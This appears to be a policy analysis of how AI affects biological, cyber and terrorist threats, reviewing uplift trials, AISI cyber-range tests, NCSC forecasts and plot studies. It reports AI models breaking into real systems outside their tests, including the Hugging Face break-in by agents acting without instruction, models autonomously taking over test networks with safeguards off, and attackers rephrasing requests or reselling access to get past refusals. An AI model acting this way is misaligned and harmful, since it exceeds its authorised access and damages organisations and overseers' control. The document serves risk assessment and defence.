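Both trials used much the same models, so newer models cannot explain the difference. The tasks are a more likely explanation. When a task requires a written answer, AI can supply it and the participant only has to recognise it, but a participant in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand.

The studies also measured success differently. The laboratory study counted a participant as successful only if they completed three hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, so AI could raise the average score even if nobody could have completed a whole project. They also collected many more results per person, which is why their study of 57 people could detect an effect more easily than the laboratory study of 153.

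The length of the trial may also have mattered, because over eight weeks people without AI can find the right videos and practise, which may shrink AI's early advantage. This explanation fits the laboratory result for growing cells, where AI users succeeded sooner but not significantly more often. It fits the computer tasks less well, since people without AI barely improved on them however long they worked.

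In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, found that part of the laboratory result came from participants choosing the wrong materials or method, which takes no manual skill to get right. This is less reassuring than the explanation many readers had drawn from the result, that tacit knowledge still protects the public. The researchers re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that began with these choices. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

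That makes the success rate for the manual part as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started correctly. Wrong advice from the models caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 may have been more able people, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with better advice. But if bad advice was part of the barrier, that part of it will shrink as models improve, and a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

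*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could help people with some university biology more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible but largely untested in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells, but none of the participants had much of it.

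### Trials of written attack plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a large Amazon study that again assessed written plans. For each of the four kinds of weapon, one group planned a fictional attack with an ordinary search engine, a second planned with the model, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Most groups had about 45 members. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

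The researchers called uplift "material" if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Uplift was material only for radiological weapons. It was smallest of the four for biological weapons, even though specialists rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans. After Amazon trained the model further and improved its filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

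Raising an alarm only when a model improves both new and revised plans makes false alarms rare, but it would miss a model that helped a great deal with new plans and not at all with revisions. The grades are also predictions, because nobody will carry out the plans.

Companies sometimes run much smaller trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI developer Reflection, describes one in which beginners spent five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. They used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Reflection wrote that, because the sample was small and included an extreme result, it could conclude only that neither model gives beginners "material" uplift.

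The trial cannot support even that, because it had no group without AI. Both models could have helped a lot without the comparison revealing it. If both groups wrote poor plans, Reflection could reasonably say that neither model was enough to make a beginner dangerous, but that claim would be about what people achieved with AI, not about uplift.

### A government trial of hacking skills

Governments have also paid for trials. A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, had only ten participants. Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial on cyberattacks from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people tested between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI and half without. Some were beginners and others had technical backgrounds. They attempted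 three simulated attacks, each with a series of steps from start to finish.

Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for beginners and 5 for technical participants. As with the core tasks in the laboratory, almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could provide very little evidence about uplift.

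AI helped beginners most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues thought it mainly gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than a steady advantage at every step. If so, AI may increase the number of people who attempt an attack more than it increases their chance of finishing one.

The result, which RAND published on 28 May 2026, was out of date within four weeks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then reported that AI agents built on models available that April had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers supplied no useful knowledge of hacking and did little except restart stuck programs. People with chatbots had failed at the harder challenges after as much as eight hours.

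This was a capability test rather than another uplift trial, because no beginners took part. But it leaves little reason to rely on the earlier finding, because anyone who can install such an agent could presumably have got the same results against these targets. The targets had no defenders watching for an intruder, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders to future tests.

### From volunteers to attackers

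The main practical problem for anyone running a trial is keeping up with new models. Developers released four frontier models during the laboratory trial, and some participants began using new ones in its final weeks. The results took another six months to publish. The AI Security Institute has found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, it would have doubled twice between the end of the trial and December 2026.

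METR, which published the reflections of one of the trial's senior researchers, proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the cost of one well-known set of biology test questions, but it took four people more than a year. The proposal works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, so it does not suit open-weight models.

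Results also depend on whether the models' safeguards were on. They were off in the laboratory trial. In the hacking trial, models refused requests from half the people who had AI, and two-fifths of those people had to ask again at least three times. The hacking trial's estimates are therefore closer to the help an ordinary customer would get, and may be too low for a determined criminal. Among the beginners solving biology problems on a computer, 90% gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, although some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

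Volunteers differ from terrorists in ways that could make a trial overstate or understate what terrorists could do. Active Site's participants were paid hourly, worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to avoid the police. A terrorist would have to find premises and buy materials without attracting attention, stages that the trial left out. But a terrorist might also persist for longer than eight weeks, or recruit somebody with training. Trials with experts would help to show how much AI helps trained people, but METR expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

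Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to carry out the real task. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so participants never carried out the whole process. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only some of the steps in an attack, and someone would have to estimate the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to do this. They estimated that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

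## What model tests and recorded intrusions show about cyberattacks

Officials can compare what models do in cyberattack tests with what attackers do to real organisations, whereas forecasters of biological attacks had to guess what laboratory results might mean in the real world. At present, the test results and the real attacks differ greatly. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that a model had repeatedly taken over a carefully secured test network, typically for less than $200. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported that attackers using AI were getting into British organisations through familiar weaknesses.

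### From "a model can" to "attackers will"

A test result is a good guide to future attacks only if attackers can get a model as capable as the one tested, without safeguards that would stop it helping them. The networks they attack must also be no harder to break into than the test network, and defenders must miss the attack or respond too late. Attackers also need a reason to change their methods, and a gang that already makes good money from stolen passwords may not have one.

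Suppose a model always succeeds on a test network, but only 10% of the attackers who want to use it can get a version that will help them. Suppose also that half of real networks are as easy to break into as the test network, and that defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise work. Then only 2.5% of the attacks these people want to carry out with the model would succeed (1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). If someone released an equally capable open-weight model, all of these attackers could use it and the figure would rise to 25%, even though the test result would be the same.

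A lack of attacks is also weak evidence that new models do not matter. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC dated the start of its marked rise to that same September.

### How a cyber range works

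AISI's most realistic tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which testers can run attacks without harming anyone. The testers build the network of an invented company, with servers, user accounts and protections. They connect a model to software that lets it type commands and read the results. They then give the model a machine to start from and a goal, such as control of the most protected part of the network. The model works alone until it reaches the goal or the run ends. Testers repeat this several times because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

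Hacking puzzles are quicker to run than ranges, but each one tests a narrower skill. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level puzzles and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4. A puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution, and it is roughly clear where to look. On a range, the model must decide where to look, keep track of what it has learned, and recover when an idea fails.

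Range results can also jump. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no retries, it will finish about one run in thirty. At 96% per step it will finish more than one in four, and at 98% about half. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does, with little warning for officials who watch only the completion rate.

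### Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a 32-step AISI range modelled on a corporate network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

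Ten attempts are too few to compare models closely. If both versions of Mythos had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such tests. Reports differ on whether GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones two or three times out of ten, but neither result is enough to tell whether it was better or worse than the original Mythos. There is firmer evidence that models had begun to complete the range.

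AISI built a route through The Last Ones for models to find, so success shows that a model can find and combine weaknesses that were planted deliberately. Real networks also have weaknesses, often many, but nobody has checked that they form a complete route.

There was also some doubt about how much Mythos had added. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in discovering flaws was less clear. Attackers who rely on published flaws only need to exploit them, so the finding was consistent with more attacks on neglected systems, even without many newly discovered flaws. On the earlier trend, models would have matched Mythos at exploiting flaws by about November, and by then newer models had gone well past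 that level.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, the NCSC helped review its design, and the work took five months. The range had no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models could find and exploit a way through such a network by themselves. The testers gave the models only the goal, administrative control of the research part of the network.

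| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models come from OpenAI. A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

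GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the difference between the two is too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra also took little more than a third as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and cost about two-fifths as much.

In AISI's tests, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this on its cyber ranges before. This suggests that AI can do more than repeat what attackers could look up for themselves.

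The test had several unusual conditions, and they did not all shift the result in the same direction. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of them.

| Condition | Likely effect on the success rate, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Higher |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms | Higher |
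| A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended | Higher |
| One of Windows' security features was off, and the software lacked the latest fixes | Higher |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear |
| No human guided the models | Lower |

It is unclear whether a larger network would be harder to attack, because it would take longer to search but probably contain more forgotten machines and more employees whom an attacker could trick. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human could improve on them. The results are evidence of the models' capability, but AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

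The configuration mistake mainly limits what the test can show about breaking in from outside. The models had no login details, but they could reach protected internal services without first taking over outward-facing machines. They still had to gain control inside the network, which is often harder than getting in during real attacks, so an official worried about a large company should probably not take much comfort from the mistake.

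The lack of defenders seems more important, because a 15-hour run gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice something and disconnect a machine. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. A different evaluation suggests that hiding is a relative weakness. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection, the new model scored 52%, barely above the older model's 51%.

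Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model succeeded in every attempt against Zero Energy, a network it also described as hardened. Both findings may be right, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed definition. It would help to know which protections stopped the model in Irregular's tests and whether Zero Energy had them.

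OpenAI calls the most dangerous level of hacking ability Critical. Under its definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. The results relate mainly to the second criterion, because the models attacked one simulated network and no real critical systems.

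The American government's centre, CAISI, also evaluates models' hacking abilities and could check some of these findings, but it has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot see whether its latest results agree with AISI's. For now, the public evidence about the most capable models comes largely from Britain's AISI, a few security companies and the models' developers.

### Whether attackers can get these models

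Between 10 and 13 November, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested a version of the model that customers cannot buy. The public versions refuse most requests for help with attacks. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely.

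These safeguards are likely to work better against attackers who want an AI agent to do everything than against experts who want help with one difficult step. Someone who needs a single answer can keep rephrasing the question, and an 8.5% chance of getting it is not very small if the developer does not notice. An attack that takes 15 hours requires repeated help from the model, which gives the developer many chances to stop it.

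Open-weight models will probably soon reduce that protection. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level during 2027, based on AISI's findings that open models are about four to six months behind. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November gives a date between March and May. This estimate assumes that open models are no further behind on the hardest tasks than on average, but nobody knows whether that is true.

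Once attackers have such a model, the cost of running it will hardly deter them. If an attack on a company's network costs $168 in computing and one attempt in a hundred leads to a $100,000 ransom, a gang would spend $16,800 on computing for each ransom it collected. It would spend more on negotiating with victims and moving the money, but tests on the ranges provide no evidence about those costs.

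Models have also reached real systems by accident in several cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Martin reported that during security tests that summer, models made by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into systems outside the test. Most of these break-ins relied on basic means, such as exposed login details. Nobody chose these targets for a test or arranged for them to be easy, so the incidents are useful evidence that models can break into real organisations, but they do little to show that this requires advanced skills.

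### What organisations are reporting

According to the NCSC's post of 24 November, the AI agent tools behind the autumn's attacks gave the typical attacker no new abilities. But they were faster than people working without them, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Murray and colleagues would class most of these advantages as "volume uplift", because they let the same attackers attempt more attacks.

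One of the tools was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, so amateurs are not the only people using these tools. Martin reported that the attacks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

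The NCSC called the rise "marked" without giving a figure, but Japan has published figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The abrupt rise needs explaining, but the figures count reports, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report. The figures also do not show how many reports there would have been without AI.

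On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). An attack on infrastructure could do far more damage than an ordinary data breach. But an automated tool may target thousands of power and water companies without getting into any of them.

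Britain's count of its most serious cyber incidents, by contrast, fell by three-fifths from one annual review to the next, while AI was improving quickly. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were "nationally significant". The previous review had counted 204 in that category, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*.

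The figures suggest that AI had not caused an obvious surge in nationally significant attacks by August, but they don't show that AI made Britain safer. In April the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had described the number of incidents as "fairly steady", which is hard to reconcile with such a steep fall, so the agency may have changed how it classifies them. The year covered by the count also ended just as AI-assisted attacks were beginning to rise. The next annual count will be a much better test of AI's effect, provided the NCSC explains any change in its definitions.

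The same review supports the view that attackers mostly use old methods. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, a deceptive message, misuse of a genuine account, or a service meant for remote access. All four routes existed before modern AI. An AI agent that tries them all at a thousand companies will leave much the same traces as a human who does so, so classifying incidents by route gives little indication of whether a human or an AI carried them out.

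### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. They offer a rare chance to check a government's forecasts about AI against what happened.

NCSC's main concern changed over time. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, its January 2024 assessment, focused on convincing emails. It predicted that AI would help low-skilled attackers most in tricking people, a "significant uplift (from low base)", and would not help them move from one machine to another inside a network. By May 2025 the agency thought the most significant development would be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. Its November 2026 assessment covers the period to 2028, and its annual review of the same month focuses more on AI as an ordinary part of states' and criminals' operations.

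Here is how some of the main judgements looked in early December 2026:

| Assessment | Judgement | NCSC's term | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Plausible, but no records separate AI's effect |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | No public evidence that they did |
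| January 2024 | Criminals will be able to obtain improved AI tools, towards 2025 and beyond | Almost certain | Correct by autumn 2026 |
| May 2025 | By 2027, AI will lead to more attacks on systems with known, unfixed flaws | Almost certain | Apparently correct |
| May 2025 | To 2027, AI will improve existing methods and not create new ones | Highly likely | Correct for the attacks the NCSC has described |
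| May 2025 | AI tools will give more groups the ability to break into systems | Highly likely | Correct |
| May 2025 | In the near term, only highly capable states will be able to use AI's full potential | None | Doubtful |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely | Disputed |

The agency's forecasting record is respectable. In 2025 it thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on bypassing the safeguards of available models and of AI-enabled security testing tools, then sell the result as a service. By the autumn of 2026, attackers in Britain were working much like this, using repurposed testing software and illegally resold access to models.

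Most of these judgements predict the direction of a change but not its size, though, which made some of them easy to get right. "AI will increase attacks" would be correct whether attacks rose by 1% or by 700%, but a minister deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know which. An agency that rates most events as almost certain also learns little about its accuracy when they happen.

The assessments were weakest on who would be able to carry out sophisticated attacks. In 2024 the assessors thought attackers would need expertise, money and good data to train AI. They saw a realistic possibility that these requirements would matter less as better models spread, and they assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period. In 2025 they still thought only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term. But OpenAI's general-purpose models solved Zero Energy without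 being trained on an attacker's private data. The obstacle for most attackers is now getting access to such a model without its safeguards, which they may gain when someone else releases one.

### What would show that the 2025 forecast was wrong

In May 2025 the NCSC said that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027, and that skilled people would still need to be involved.

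On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a probability of 25–35%, so the event could happen without showing that the assessors had judged badly. About three in ten events judged unlikely should occur. Forecasters often measure accuracy by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. One bad score would count only slightly against the NCSC. The added sentence about skilled people is easier to refute because it gave no probability.

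Much also depends on what "development" means. If it means that such attacks become technically possible, Zero Energy is strong evidence that this has happened. The models received a goal and did everything else themselves, including some original research. The claim that skilled people must take part therefore looks hard to maintain for networks of this kind, even though a defender of the forecast could rightly point out that nobody was guarding the network, that the models started with more access than AISI intended, and that taking control of one part of a network is not a whole attack.

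If "development" means that attackers actually use such methods, public evidence has not yet disproved the forecast. The attacks described in the NCSC's November post were highly automated but exploited old weaknesses. The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest case to reconcile with the forecast, because the agents attacked a real company without a human telling them to, which is about as automated as an attack can be. But no criminal or state was behind it, and whether it contradicts the forecast also depends on how "advanced" is defined.

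A fair test would specify in advance which attacks count. The attack should hit a real organisation with people defending it, and the humans behind it should make no further decisions after choosing the target and the goal. It should also include something a competent attacker could not have done with published tools. "To 2027" needs a date, since it could mean the start or end of the year.

Even then, somebody would have to prove that no human was involved, and victims cannot tell whether a person or a model is carrying out the attack. If the attackers used a commercial model, its developer may have records of the conversation. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators may have to seize the machines. The forecast could therefore be wrong for months or years before anyone could show it, and the delay will grow as attackers move to open models.

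The newer forecasts have similar problems. The annual review calls it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware, or malicious software, in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That could mean software that AI wrote or software that queries an AI model while it runs. The first kind would be very hard to recognise afterwards, though the second might leave traces. The agency also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI "routinely" by 2028, but does not say how often that is. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency thought in June 2026 that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The "likely" and "highly likely" judgements are about different events, so the stronger wording does not mean the agency became more worried.

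The Five Eyes statement of 22 June covered a much shorter period. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes it as a rare joint warning that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The reports from Britain and Japan that autumn fit that warning well. The agencies' prediction that AI would transform attack and defence is still too vague to be judged right or wrong.

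### A step change, or old weaknesses exploited faster

On 24 November the NCSC said that AI lets attackers exploit familiar weaknesses more quickly, but on 1 December it announced a major step change in what AI can do. The two statements support quite different accounts of what is happening.

One argument for a step change is the speed of progress. No publicly released model had completed the Last Ones test before April 2026. By November, two models could reliably beat a much harder test network, which had no planted route for attackers, the first time it was used. Doing so involved original research and cost about as much as a hotel room. The NCSC now thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British organisations' networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. It says any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier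 is probably out of date.

The other account is based on real attacks. Martin quotes Horne as saying that the danger is growing because attackers can now discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Even state-sponsored hackers often use flaws that already have a fix. On this account, companies have put off repairs for years and AI is making that delay more dangerous, so spending money on basic security will do more good than worrying about what a model did in a laboratory. The agency also warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that "AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

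The accounts are largely compatible, because one is about the best models with their safeguards off and the other is about the tools attackers already have. If the usual delay holds, criminals will have something like today's best models in 2027. Even finding old weaknesses can be a major change when it is done at scale. A company's forgotten password can go unnoticed for ten years because attackers spend their time elsewhere, but an AI agent can check for it in minutes.

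Model tests and recorded intrusions differ on whether good security practice will be enough. If attackers continue to use old weaknesses, an organisation that fixes them promptly should be fairly safe. But Zero Energy already followed many recommended practices, and the models still got through. Nobody has publicly tested whether they would have done so with a competent security team watching. AISI could learn a lot by repeating the test with defenders, the intended starting position and fully updated software.

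Incident records could also help. If the NCSC published the share of successful attacks that hit organisations with every available fix installed, a rise in that share during 2027 would be evidence that the new abilities had reached attackers. If the share stayed low while total attacks rose, the second account would be more plausible. Counting AI-assisted attacks alone would not distinguish the two accounts, because the number would rise under either.

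The NCSC believes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" as AI develops. They own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. Zero Energy left out most of this advantage because it had no defenders to react. Defenders can also use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. In a government pilot called Project DROMOS, AI found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

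Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely and autonomous defences are not yet reliable. An attacker can let an AI agent experiment and ignore its mistakes, but a hospital that lets one change its systems may shut down something patients need. Chismon's view is compatible with the agency's, which is that defenders could have an advantage in the long run, though the agency warns that this "is not a given".

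The agency's view seems right about what defenders could do, but many have owned and controlled their networks for decades without fixing known flaws. AI-assisted repair may even make defence harder for the slowest of them. Horne noted that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had more than a thousand fixes in one month. Attackers can use each published fix to find the same flaw on machines that have not yet been updated. In 2025 the NCSC said the first attacks usually came within days of a flaw's announcement, and it expected AI to shorten that time. It now wants organisations to fix their internet-facing systems within hours.

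## Judging the terrorist threat from few cases

The NCSC receives well over a thousand reports of cyberattacks a year, so it can soon check its forecasts against some evidence. Officials who assess terrorism have much less evidence. According to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*, the European Commission's figures for the European Union (EU) list 120 terrorist attacks in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The total fell by about half while chatbots were spreading, but this is not evidence that chatbots prevented attacks. If five of the 58 attacks would not have happened without AI, the total would not show it, because it rises and falls by far more than five for other reasons.

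Plotters also hide what they are doing, so officials learn most about the ones police catch. A plot that police stop early leaves little evidence of whether it would have worked.

### Attacks that have not happened

There are almost no recorded cases of the worst kinds of attack. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nobody has publicly linked AI to a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence about the yearly risk. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of four years passing without one. If it were 10% a year, the chance would still be 66%. At 95% confidence, four years without an attack rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%.

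A change in the risk is harder still to detect. If AI had doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, officials would need about 900 years of records to have an 80% chance of noticing. So they have to rely on indirect evidence, mostly plots that police stopped, interviews with people who have left armed groups, and tests of what information a would-be attacker can get from chatbots.

### Five uses of AI

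Assessors usually separate the ways terrorists might use AI, because the evidence for each is so different. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026), an article in the journal CTC Sentinel, covers propaganda, recruitment and radicalisation, reconnaissance, and methods of attack. Methods of attack are worth dividing further, since someone who wants to use a knife or a homemade bomb faces very different problems from someone who wants a CBRN weapon.

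Propaganda is the easiest terrorist use of AI to observe, because terrorists publish it. They already use language models to write, translate and transcribe material. It is less clear how much this helps them. Glazzard and colleagues point out that people resist persuasion and that everybody else can also produce more content, so terrorists still have to compete for attention.

Radicalisation concerns intent, whereas most of the evidence about AI and cyberattacks concerns capability. The best-known British case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Chail had discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". The messages are not enough to tell whether he would have gone to Windsor without that conversation. Glazzard and colleagues think that technology rarely causes radicalisation by itself. Adam Hadley, who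 runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, is more worried. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) argues that a chatbot can ease a person's doubts and take their project seriously, and that small nudges add up over a long conversation. Both positions are plausible, but neither article measures the effect.

Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI makes planning and reconnaissance more efficient, but add that terrorists have been able to study targets from their laptops for many years. Researchers have paid little attention to this use of AI. Of the 28 studies in one systematic review of AI and terrorism, only one discussed how easier access to information benefits terrorists, and it did so in passing.

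AI can offer little help with many conventional attacks. Driving a car into a crowd, for example, takes hardly any technical advice. A bomb-maker needs more, and a chatbot might correct the bomb-maker's mistakes or, if its answers are wrong, cause new ones.

CBRN weapons demand the most knowledge, but knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). An attacker also needs materials and organisation. Some groups may not want such weapons, because indiscriminate killing can alienate the local people they rely on for recruits and money. Al-Qaeda did want them and spent heavily on research in the 1990s and early 2000s, yet Glazzard and colleagues say it has still not demonstrated a serious capability to use them. In the biology trials, few beginners finished the laboratory work even with AI, which suggests that amateurs also need more than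 knowledge.

Glazzard and colleagues conclude that AI offers terrorists efficiency more than new abilities. That may well be right, but faster preparation also gives the police fewer chances to notice a plot. This matters even though a lone terrorist usually attacks only once, so that saving time does not lead to more attacks as it can in fraud. If police had a 10% chance of discovering a plot in each week of preparation, they would discover 57% of plots that took eight weeks and only 19% of those that took two. AI would shorten a plot this much only if research took most of the time, rather than buying materials or building up the courage to attack.

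### Plots in Europe and North America

On 28 October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a study of plots in Europe and North America in which people had used chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* covers operational use, meaning help with an attack itself, and excludes propaganda. It counts "at least eleven" plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025, but its analysis includes twelve, one of which may fall outside that period. The discrepancy matters little because both numbers are too small to support a percentage.

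The ICCT study opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Canadian police alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but most details remain secret. People who compile lists of AI-related plots can include a case like this long before anyone outside the investigation can judge what the AI contributed.

Small Wars Journal (2025) used a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025 and sorted AI's involvement into three roles. Attackers used it to learn about subjects ranging from secrecy to explosives, to create pictures of their intended attacks, and to refine their plans through conversation. These roles differ in importance, since correcting a mistake in a plan may make an attack more likely to succeed, while creating a picture of it may not.

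To find out whether AI made a difference to a plot, an analyst would have to establish whether the plotter followed the chatbot's advice, whether the advice was correct, whether the plotter could have found it as easily elsewhere, and whether the plot would have failed without it. Police can often use a suspect's phone to check whether the suspect followed the advice. Deciding whether the plot would have failed without it requires a judgement about something that did not happen, and two competent analysts may disagree. Even if they agreed that AI had been decisive in none of twelve plots, and the twelve were a fair sample, AI could still be decisive in as many as 22% of such plots.

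Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) reported a larger count of more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes mass violence as well as terrorism, so it is not directly comparable with ICCT's.

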